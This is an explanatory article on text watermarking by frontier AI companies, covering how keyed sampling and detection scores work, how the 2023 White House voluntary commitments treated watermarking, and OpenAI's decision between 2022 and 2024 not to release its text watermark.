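# Text watermarking by frontier AI companies as a test of verifiable industry commitments

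## How a text watermark works and what a promise to use one covers

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of an AI language model. The company running the model adds the pattern as the text is generated, and readers cannot see it. Someone with the right secret number, called the key, can use a program called a detector to estimate how likely it is that the company's model wrote at least part of a passage. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, publicly described the idea in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He wanted to make it harder to pass off machine-written text as human, such as in student essays or mass propaganda comments on blogs.

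OpenAI already had a working prototype at that point. Google began marking text from its Gemini models in 2024, but most other leading companies waited until 2026, when European Union law required them to act. The delay makes text watermarking a useful case for studying whether outsiders can tell if an AI company has kept a promise to adopt a safety measure. For watermarks, that depends a good deal on how they work.

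### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word, and the GPT models of 2022 chose from about 100,000 of them. At each step, the neural network gives every token a probability of coming next, and ordinary software on the company's server then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives an example in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and", the words "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not, so the software uses a random number to choose between the first two.

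A watermark replaces the source of the random numbers and leaves the neural network unchanged. The server feeds the key, the last few tokens and a candidate token into a pseudorandom function, a formula that returns a number between 0 and 1. The same input always gives the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can check afterwards whether the moves match the digits.

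Aaronson explained his rule for using these numbers in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). Each candidate i has a probability p_i from the model and a keyed number r_i between 0 and 1. The server picks the candidate with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i). A small probability makes the exponent large, and raising a number below 1 to a large power shrinks it, so the server picks an unlikely candidate only when its keyed number is very close to 1.

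Take one step of the weather sentence. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key yields 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The scores are:

- "overcast": 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315
- "grey": 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.410

So the server writes "grey", even though the model gave "overcast" a slightly higher probability. With different preceding words or a different key, the numbers would change and the server might write "overcast".

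"Overcast" would win exactly 60% of the time, assuming that the keyed numbers are uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A candidate with probability p scores below a value x with probability x^p, so its score has density p·x^(p−1) at x. It wins with a score of x if all the other candidates score below x. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of this is x^(1−p). When the density is multiplied by this chance, the powers of x cancel. The result is p for every x between 0 and 1, so the candidate's total chance of winning is p.

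In *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe the rule as a race in which each candidate runs a lane of random length −ln(r) at speed p. In the weather example, the lanes are 0.693 and 0.357 long, the finishing times are about 1.16 and 0.89, and "grey" wins. When lane lengths are drawn this way, each candidate wins a share of races equal to its speed.

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over keys, it leaves the probability of each next word unchanged. But a company does not draw a new key for every answer. Under one fixed key, Aaronson's rule gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, as Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TextSeal*. It can also get stuck in a loop when a phrase recurs within an answer, because the same preceding tokens produce the same numbers again. *TextSeal* proposes switching at random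 between two keys. Google's method for Gemini, a kind of tournament between candidate words, avoids the problem in another way. OpenAI's textGrain limits how far the key determines each word. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that heavy editing can hide textGrain's mark in cases where a mark made by Aaronson's rule would still be detectable. They trace this weakness to details of textGrain's construction, and give a toy scheme that limits the key's influence equally but avoids the weakness.

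### Scoring a passage

The detector sees only the finished text. It has no prompt, so it cannot reconstruct the probabilities. With the key, though, it can recompute the keyed number r of every token from the few tokens before it. Words that won their place under Aaronson's rule tend to have high values of r, and his score adds these up in a way that rewards values near 1:

score = sum over all tokens of ln(1/(1 − r))

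The law firm Cravath gives an example in *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023). A model has written "I went to the library before it" and gives "closed" a probability of 0.40 and "rained" 0.30. The keyed numbers are 0.3 for "closed" and 0.9 for "rained", so the rule picks "rained". A detector later adds ln(1/(1 − 0.9)), or 2.30, to the score for that word. If a human had written "closed" there, the detector would have added only 0.36.

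One word can't show that a text is marked, since a human could also have written "rained", so the detector adds up the scores of all the tokens. In text unconnected to the key, r is uniform, and each token adds 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1. The score for 200 unmarked tokens has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of √200, about 14. The detector's operator then chooses a false positive rate, the share of unmarked passages that the detector wrongly reports as marked. For a rate of 1%, the normal approximation puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, near 233.

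The normal curve only approximates the distribution of the sum. The exact distribution is a Gamma, which has a slightly fatter right tail and raises the 1% threshold to about 234. The difference hardly matters at 1%, but it does matter at the stricter false positive rates one would want before accusing anyone. For a rate of one in 100,000, the normal curve gives a threshold near 260, but unmarked passages exceed 260 more than four times as often as intended.

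Repetition is a bigger problem. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages under ten keys and found far more false positives than the theory predicted. A bulleted list repeats the same few tokens, so the detector counts the same keyed number each time, and a number that is high by chance inflates the score. Under a related watermark, one unmarked passage of this kind got a score that should occur by chance once in 10^21 tries. The team fixed both problems by using the exact distribution and by scoring each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. The measured rates then matched the theory for any scheme that looks at least one token back. The operator of a carefully built detector can therefore calculate its false positive rate in advance, regardless of who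 wrote the text or in what style.

### Length and freedom of word choice

There is no such guarantee for the detection rate, the share of marked passages that the detector finds. That rate depends on how much choice the model had among words.

When two words are equally likely, Aaronson's rule picks the one with the larger keyed number. The larger of two random numbers adds 1.5 to the score on average, compared with 1 for unmarked text. With n equally likely words, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so it stays at 1 when only one word is possible. If every token is a choice between two equally likely words, a marked text of 200 tokens scores about 300, far above the threshold of 233, and the detector will nearly always find it. A marked passage of 20 such tokens averages 30, below the exact 1% threshold of about 32, and the detector misses more than half of these passages. Longer texts are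 easier to detect because the surplus grows in proportion to length, while the random noise grows only with the square root of length.

Real text is more predictable than a series of coin tosses. Aaronson's example was "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. If the only alternative is a word with a 1% chance, watermarking that choice raises the average score from 1 to about 1.05. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry a mark only in its spacing, if anywhere. Anthropic makes the same point about "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica", and about code, where a different symbol can break the program and most of the free choices are in places like comments.

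If one token in ten of a 200-token passage of this kind is an even choice and the context forces the rest, marked text scores 210 on average, and a detector with a threshold of 233 catches roughly one such passage in twenty. Text this predictable is not unusual. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, measured the Llama and Mistral models on routine tasks and found that at over 90% of steps the most likely token had a probability of at least one half.

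The usual measure of this freedom is entropy, which is zero when the next word is certain and grows as the probabilities spread over more words. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens a detector needs grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the amount of text needed, while cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles that amount. In his 2022 lecture, he reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal with OpenAI's prototype. The European rules appear to allow for this, since the glossary of the EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens from marking, according to the United Nations University.

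Editing and mixing weaken the signal further. Aaronson's prototype computed each keyed number from five tokens, the candidate and the four before it, so changing one word spoils the numbers of up to five tokens. With a shorter window, the mark would survive more editing, but the same combinations would recur more often and make the text repetitive. Even with a window of one preceding token, Fernandez and colleagues saw the detection rate, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, fall from 66% to 20% when each token had a 30% chance of being replaced. A full paraphrase or a machine translation by another system removes the mark.

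Pasting marked text into a longer document has a similar effect, because the human-written words add noise but no signal. In the *TextSeal* experiments, scoring the whole document no longer detected a 400-token marked passage at the 1% level once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. A detector that searched for marked stretches could still find the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens.

### Watermarks, classifiers and file metadata

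News reports often group watermark detectors with AI-text classifiers, which guess from style alone whether a machine wrote something. Pangram is a current example and GPTZero an early one. Classifiers need no key or cooperation from the AI company and can be used on text from any model, but their errors depend on style. Aaronson recalled in 2023 that early classifiers had mistaken the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible for machine output. He also expected the task to get harder over time, because language models are built to predict what a human would write. His argument is about the trend, not how accurate any given classifier is today. However accurate a classifier is, its operator can only estimate its false positive rate from samples of human writing, and a person whose prose resembles a chatbot's may face a much higher rate than the average.

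Anthropic's watermark detector can show only whether Claude was likely involved in producing a passage. It does not detect text from other companies' models, and a negative result does not mean that a human wrote the passage. Even when the result is positive, Claude may have only translated or heavily edited something that a person wrote.

Signed file metadata is a third technique, which companies often announce together with watermarking. Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, software attaches a cryptographically signed note to an image or other file, recording what produced it. Anyone with a C2PA reader can check the note without a secret key or the company's permission. But the note is separate from the content, so taking a screenshot or changing the file format removes it. A paragraph copied from a chat window has no file to carry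 a note, so text needs a mark in the words themselves.

Instead of watermarking, a company could store every answer its model gives and search the archive on request. Aaronson considered this for OpenAI and thought it might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but he worried about privacy. People edit what they copy, so the search would have to match fragments, and a clever user could then submit fragments to learn what others had been asking the model.

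### Six claims in one promise

A verifiable commitment is a promise stated so that someone other than the promiser can establish whether the promiser kept it. "We will watermark our models' text" looks like one promise. It contains at least six claims, each of which can be true while another is false:

1. A mark exists: some output of the company's models really does match a key.
2. The mark has a stated coverage, meaning the share of the company's text that carries it across models, products, regions and settings.
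3. The detector has stated error rates.
4. The mark does not make the text worse.
5. The mark does not identify users.
6. People outside the company can use the detector.

The existence of a mark is the weakest of these, because marking the output of one model in one product would satisfy it. Most of the qualifications concern coverage. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support model by model, with separate columns for the company's own products and for cloud services such as AWS. It also warns that several older models may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes temperature or two related settings, which control how much randomness goes into each choice of token. These settings matter because at a temperature of zero the server always takes the likeliest token, so the keyed random number has no effect. Testing one Claude model in the chat app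 would therefore reveal little about what a business customer gets through a cloud service.

A false positive rate and a detection rate mean little without each other. Any company can reach a tiny false positive rate by raising the threshold until the detector finds almost nothing. A useful statement gives both rates for a given length and kind of text, and for the system as customers use it. The system matters because speculative decoding, a common way to save time, can make a watermark harder to detect. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. When Meta's researchers tested their first TextSeal scheme on 200-token answers, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the detector found 81% of marked answers under ordinary decoding and 71% under speculative decoding. A later section examines the error rates OpenAI has published for its 2026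 watermark.

A proof that a scheme is distortion-free does not fully settle whether watermarking lowers quality, because it covers one word at a time and an average over all keys, while users get whole answers under one or two keys. Quality therefore has to be measured too. In the *TextSeal* study, annotators compared marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions in five languages. They preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and the other 4,737 comparisons were ties. On two coding benchmarks the marked model scored about two points lower, partly because it left out a line that imports a standard library. The researchers reran some of the benchmarks with other keys and random seeds and concluded that differences of this size were within the normal variation. These results are fairly good evidence that the watermark preserves quality in ordinary answers to questions.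 I am less confident that it does so in code, where one missing line makes an answer fail.

The claim about user identification is separate because a watermark can carry a message. Fernandez and colleagues showed how to hide a string of bits in the pattern, which could record, for example, which version of a model wrote a text. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for embedding and recovering such messages. A company could use the bits for an account number, or it could give each customer a different key and test which one matches a text. Anthropic states that its mark contains nothing about users, organisations or chats. Nobody can confirm that by reading Claude's answers, because a mark containing an account number would look just as random to anyone without the key.

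Access to the detector affects how far outsiders can check the other claims. In the 2023 interview, the host, Daniel Filan, imagined investigators asking OpenAI whether its model wrote a letter that helped a terrorist. If OpenAI said no, he asked, how would they know it had run the detector at all? Aaronson answered that he would like a scheme with two keys, a private one for inserting the mark and a public one that anyone could use to check for it, but that he did not know how to build such a scheme.

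Publishing the ordinary key would let anyone run the test, but it would also let people edit marked text until the detector no longer found the watermark, or forge the watermark on text the model never wrote. Meta's 2026 schemes partly solve this problem by marking text with two keys. The company can publish one for a weaker public test and keep the other private for full-strength checks and for exposing forgeries.

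## The 2023 White House commitments and the studies that scored them

On 21 July 2023, eight months after Aaronson's lecture, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the US government that they would help people recognise AI-generated content. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The promise was the fifth of eight voluntary commitments. Others dealt with safety testing, public reporting and the security of model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model.

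### What the wording covers

The White House described the promise in two documents, which differ on whether it includes text. According to the fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would develop technical mechanisms, such as a watermarking system, to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated". An ordinary reader would assume that "content" includes chatbot answers.

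*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document containing the full list of commitments, states the promise more narrowly. The fifth commitment uses the phrase "audio or visual content" six times and never mentions text. One sentence, on detection tools, refers only to "a particular piece of content", but the sentences around it concern sound and images. A company could therefore keep the commitment in full without watermarking its chatbot's text. OpenAI already had a working text watermark, but it did not break its promise to the White House by leaving the tool unreleased.

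Press reports also differed on whether the watermarks would cover text. *AI*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, said they would cover "text, images, audio and videos". An agency story was closer to the full document. The Star's version, *Tech titans promise watermarks to expose AI creations* (2023), referred to watermarks on "fabricated images", and Jacaranda FM's version, under the same title, quoted a White House official saying that the pledge "applies to audio and visual content". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) gave the same interpretation.

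The full document also limits which audio and images count:

- In July 2023 the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the examples. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out this restriction within days.
- The marking duty covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark. Existing products could stay unmarked, and a company that was slow to develop a watermark also put off the duty to use one.
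- Either a watermark or provenance data is enough, so a company could rely on file metadata that a screenshot removes.
- Content that people can readily tell from reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the first of these limits for the September signatories by comparing a new model with the best one the company itself had produced. Under the July wording, a smaller firm could have kept releasing better models without passing the industry frontier, and none of them would have been covered.

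The commitment is thin compared with the six claims in the previous section. It requires companies to mark some content and include an identifier of the service or model that created it. The mark must be "robust", but the commitment does not define that word with a detection rate or false positive rate, and it sets no requirement for quality. The mark "need not" identify users, so companies may leave out user information but are not barred from including it. The companies also agreed to develop detection tools but did not specify who could use them.

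The document also sets no deadline for any of this and names no one to check it. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reported that White House chief of staff Jeff Zients acknowledged that the agreements had no defined recourse if a company fell short. He added that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them. The administration presented the commitments as temporary. Its September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a "bridge to government action", and the companies intended them to last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

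Even so, some observers thought watermarking was the one promise that the public could hold companies to. *Bravo to AI companies that agreed to voluntary commitments*, a letter that DeepLearning.AI published the following week, dismissed most of the other commitments as too vague to measure but called watermarking "concrete and actionable" and a test of whether the soft approach to regulation worked. The letter relied on the fact sheet's broad wording. The companies had promised nothing about text, so the test could not be applied there.

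### Scoring sixteen companies from their own documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, for 480 scores in all. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers gathered evidence up to 31 December 2024 and did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

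Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time, so the scorers evidently had a good deal to interpret in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Apple came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for these seven companies and Stability AI.

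| Company | All commitments | Content provenance | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 100% (by default) | 67% |
| Google | 76.7% | 100% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 100% (audio by default) | 33% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 75% | 0% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

Content provenance, the commitment that includes watermarking, had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92.2%. Its four indicators cover marks for audio, marks for visual content, detection tools and work on industry standards. None concerns text, so the scores did not depend on whether Google watermarked Gemini's answers or OpenAI watermarked ChatGPT's.

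Much of the 92.2% also comes from companies that had nothing to mark. The flagship models of eight signatories, including Anthropic, produced neither audio nor images, and the researchers gave each of these companies all four points by default. Amazon got its audio point the same way. These default points made up 33 of the 59 awarded for provenance. Without the four default points, and with the maximum cut to 26, Anthropic's overall score would fall only from 80% to 77%, but Inflection's would fall from 37% to 27%. Among the eight companies that did make audio or images, the provenance average was about 84%, still higher than for any other commitment.

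Companies scored lowest on weight security, whose three indicators cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure matches the detailed tables, which give Palantir all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer. With zero for Palantir, the average is 16.7% and 11 of the 16 companies have no points, as the abstract reports. Under either method, no company that develops frontier models earned all three points.

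### What a published statement proves

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of action, though the company may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points but reply that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show how well Google or Meta protects its weights.

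A point has the opposite weakness, since it may rest only on the company's word. Amazon earned its point for visual content because it said that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. The research team did not generate Nova images to check. Meta earned the point for detection tools by saying it was building some, whereas Apple got none for saying it intended to label images in their metadata. Scoring was also uneven for access to weights. Google earned a point for general access controls, while Cohere, which had made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure, got none because the statement did not refer to weights.

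Reviewers also disagreed about OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI received credit on both bug bounty indicators, one of them because it had extended the programme to "model issues". In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the programme excluded issues with OpenAI's models. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, because the vague language allowed it.

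Eight of the signatories had published material on how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept their claims. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for sharing only when it went beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them, but noted that the page does not establish whether the company has kept them.

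Meta also answered a criticism in the Transformer article. The White House text lists a model's ability to copy itself among the risks to test for, and Stein-Perlman had found no sign that Meta did so. A spokesperson replied that Meta does not test for self-replication specifically but does assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor. Readers could judge that reply because the commitment named the risk. The fifth commitment does not specify what a robust watermark must survive, so a company could answer a similar criticism by pointing to almost any watermark.

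Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to meet each one. This would address much of the companies' failure to disclose what they have done. It would do less about unsupported statements unless the reports included something outsiders could test.

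### Testing the images

Researchers could run such a test themselves for images. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rule applied. Ten came from companies that had built their own models, and 15 used other developers' models through a paid connection or otherwise disclosed whose model they ran. Another ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the last 15 were apps and websites that offered a model under their own brand without disclosing its origin.

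The researchers generated at least two images with each system, using the prompt "A PhD student" and a prompt for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They searched the files for metadata, ran the C2PA verification tool, and tried the two invisible-watermark detectors they could obtain, one from Google and one from an open-source library. They also read each provider's documentation and any available code.

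The researchers found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). The abstract calls the watermarking in these systems "adequate", which is generous. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Six others relied entirely on plain metadata, which the researchers doubt would meet the EU's standard of robustness. The remaining eight (16% of all systems) had a stronger mark on every image tested. Only four systems (8%) automatically put a visible label on the deepfake and gave users no way to switch it off or pay to have it removed.

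Most of the 50 providers had never signed the White House commitments, so the 38% figure does not measure how well the signatories complied. The signatories did better. ChatGPT, Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio all had a machine-readable mark. But the marks were often missing when someone else ran the model. Two Stability AI models produced unmarked images through Hugging Face's standard interface, even though the company marked images in its own app. Scoring only a company's flagship product would miss this gap.

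Rijsbosch and colleagues could have missed watermarks they had no detector for, and saving an image from a site without a download button may have stripped its metadata. They also accepted a provider's documentation as evidence of a mark, so their count is not based entirely on tests.

Still, the tests found watermarks that a study of disclosures would have missed. Eight systems had invisible watermarks, which were undisclosed in six. The researchers found these six because the open-source library that inserts the watermarks includes a detector. Meta, which received a full score for provenance in the White House study, claimed to put an invisible watermark in its AI images, but the researchers could not check this because Meta had not shared the model needed to detect it.

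## OpenAI's decision not to release its text watermark, 2022 to 2024

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for content provenance, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. By then the company had spent about two years deciding whether to switch on a watermark for ChatGPT's text, a medium the White House commitments did not cover. Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from Aaronson, who devised the watermark, and from an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that drew on internal documents and sources inside the company.

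### From prototype to press report

Aaronson began working at OpenAI in 2022, on leave from the University of Texas at Austin. He told AXRP that trolls had been impersonating people on his blog, and that he realised GPT would make this much easier. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built the watermark prototype. In his lecture that November, Aaronson said he hoped OpenAI could introduce the watermark with future GPT releases.

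ChatGPT came out the same month, and schools soon started banning it for fear of cheating. OpenAI's first public response was an AI-text classifier, released on 31 January 2023. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) described it as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine". The developers, including Aaronson and Kirchner, trained a language model on pairs of human and AI passages about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, according to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023). The company warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision.

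At those rates, the classifier would have worked poorly in a classroom. If ChatGPT had written 200 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would have flagged 52 of those and 72 of the 800 that students wrote themselves, so most of the flagged students would have been innocent. A challenge set presumably contains harder cases than ordinary essays, so the rates on ordinary essays may have been better.

On 20 July 2023, the day before the White House announced the voluntary commitments, OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy. In a notice on the classifier's page, OpenAI said it was researching better techniques for text, but it mentioned a commitment only for audio and visual content.

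OpenAI kept the watermark internal. In the 2023 interview, Aaronson said that the company was "still weighing the pros and cons" of putting it on the production server. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), which summarises the Journal's report, says the tool had been ready for about a year by August 2024. One insider told the Journal that releasing it was just a matter of pressing a button. In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all wanted to move slowly and cautiously towards deployment.

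OpenAI discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. According to The Decoder, it also wanted a plan by autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, and believed its "credibility as responsible actors" would otherwise be at risk.

The Journal published its report on 4 August 2024. OpenAI confirmed the tool's existence the same day in an update to its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark's existence had been public since Aaronson's 2022 lecture, but the report revealed that the tool had been ready for a year, how well OpenAI thought it worked, and what the company had learned by asking its users.

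### How effective the watermark was

According to the internal documents, the method was 99.9% effective, given enough text. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) took this to mean that the detector found 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. But in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson used the number for the confidence with which a key holder could say that a document came from ChatGPT. The press accounts do not give a false positive rate or the amount of text needed.

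The length of text needed for detection depends heavily on how often the model has a real choice of words. Suppose a detector using Aaronson's score must find 99.9% of marked passages and wrongly flag only 0.1% of unmarked ones. If every token is an even choice between two words, the detector needs about 170 tokens, or one paragraph. If only one token in ten is such a choice and the context forces the rest, it needs more than 15,000 tokens, which is longer than most student essays. The reported figure could therefore be accurate for open-ended prose but of little help to a teacher checking a short, formulaic assignment.

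According to BGR, OpenAI also found that the watermark did not make ChatGPT's writing worse, which removed one of the more obvious reasons for not releasing it.

### What the surveys can show

In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey in which supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one. It also surveyed ChatGPT users that month. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, which the software developer Willison (2024) quoted, 69% of users believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

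Several news outlets misstated the second result. BGR wrote in its introduction that about a third of users would stop using ChatGPT, though it gave the correct wording further down. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported that 30% said they would probably switch to a rival. TechSpot kept "less often" but dropped the condition that a rival had no watermark. That condition matters because the survey did not establish how many people would use ChatGPT less if every chatbot had a watermark.

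The press accounts contain few other details about how OpenAI conducted the surveys. They omit the sample sizes, the full questions, how the company chose respondents, and which countries the worldwide survey covered. A sample of heavy users or students could have given quite different results from a sample of all account holders.

Even a well-designed survey of this kind would be weak evidence of what users would do, because it is easier to say you would use a product less than to switch to another one. The users were also imagining a feature they had never tried and could not have seen in the text, in a product that had been public for five months. "Less" might mean one question fewer a week or almost no use at all. The survey could also understate how much use would fall, since students who relied on ChatGPT to cheat had a reason to hide that from OpenAI. Anthropic's 2026 rollout, covered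 in a later section, provides some evidence of how users react to a real watermark.

The 69% figure measures what users expected, not the watermark's accuracy. The question concerned "cheating detection technology" in general, and some respondents may have had OpenAI's classifier in mind, which had a 9% false positive rate and was still online that month. But their worry can also apply to an accurate watermark. A teacher who learns that ChatGPT helped with an essay may conclude that the student cheated, even if the school allowed that use.

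### The reasons OpenAI gave in public

In its August 2024 update, OpenAI said that the watermark survived light editing but that bad actors could easily remove it. Its other stated reasons for not releasing the watermark were possible harm to people writing in a second language, the number of false positives in large volumes of text, and the promise of alternative methods. The update did not mention losing users.

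Aaronson had openly acknowledged the first weakness in 2022, when he still hoped for a rollout. He has also argued that a watermark can be useful without stopping everyone. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), he observed that most students who cheat make little effort, "otherwise they'd do the work". OpenAI itself accepted a removable mark for images. In the post it updated in August, it announced that it was joining the steering committee of C2PA and admitted that people could remove C2PA metadata. Ease of removal is a good reason not to rely on a watermark against an organised propaganda campaign, but a much weaker reason to do without one in schools.

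The concern about second-language writers involves two problems that are easily confused. One is the bias of AI-text classifiers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven classifiers on human-written essays. The classifiers were almost always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders. But they wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (Liang, 2025, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). Of those 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one classifier and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had more predictable wording than the others, which suggests that the classifiers were penalising a limited vocabulary.

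A watermark detector does not share the bias of other AI detectors, because its false positive rate does not depend on writing style. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* nevertheless suggested that OpenAI's tool might be biased in the same way. OpenAI instead said that watermarking could stigmatise non-native speakers' use of AI as a writing aid, which can happen even when the detector is right.

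When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the classifiers flagged far fewer of them. With a watermark, the same polishing could have put a detectable mark in an essay whose ideas and argument were the student's own, while a native speaker who didn't need the help would hand in unmarked text. The concern is therefore reasonable, though OpenAI gave no figures and said only that its research suggested a disproportionate effect. The harm would depend on what schools and employers do with a positive result.

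The worry about false positives is also valid, but the operator can reduce them by choosing a stricter threshold. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 10,000 of ten million human-written essays. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would wrongly flag 100, and by Aaronson's formula it would need only about two-thirds more text to be equally reliable. The risk of false positives justifies setting the threshold carefully and refusing to judge short passages, but it hardly seems to justify having no detector, particularly for a company that had offered the public a classifier with a 9% false positive rate.

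OpenAI described an alternative, signed metadata for text, which would produce no false positives. The company said it was too early to judge how well this would work. But metadata is lost when a student copies and pastes text, so it could not have replaced the watermark for the use that schools cared about most.

OpenAI also said it had prioritized audio and images because many people considered them riskier. That may well explain how OpenAI assigned its researchers in 2022 and 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company left a finished text tool unused for another year.

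### Adding a mark and offering a detector

Most of these objections concern the detector, because a watermark cannot lead to false accusations or stigmatise writers if nobody tests for it. OpenAI could have watermarked ChatGPT's text and kept the detector private while it studied error rates. If it had later offered a detector, people could have tested text generated in the meantime, which they can never do for text generated without a watermark.

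Keeping the detector private would also have addressed a security problem. Aaronson told Axios that the simplest service would be a web page where anyone could paste in text and get an answer. OpenAI was wary of this from the start because an attacker could use the page too. According to Gizmodo, the company worried that someone might work out the watermarking technique if the detector became widely available. As a compromise, its staff discussed giving access only to educators or to companies that help schools detect plagiarism.

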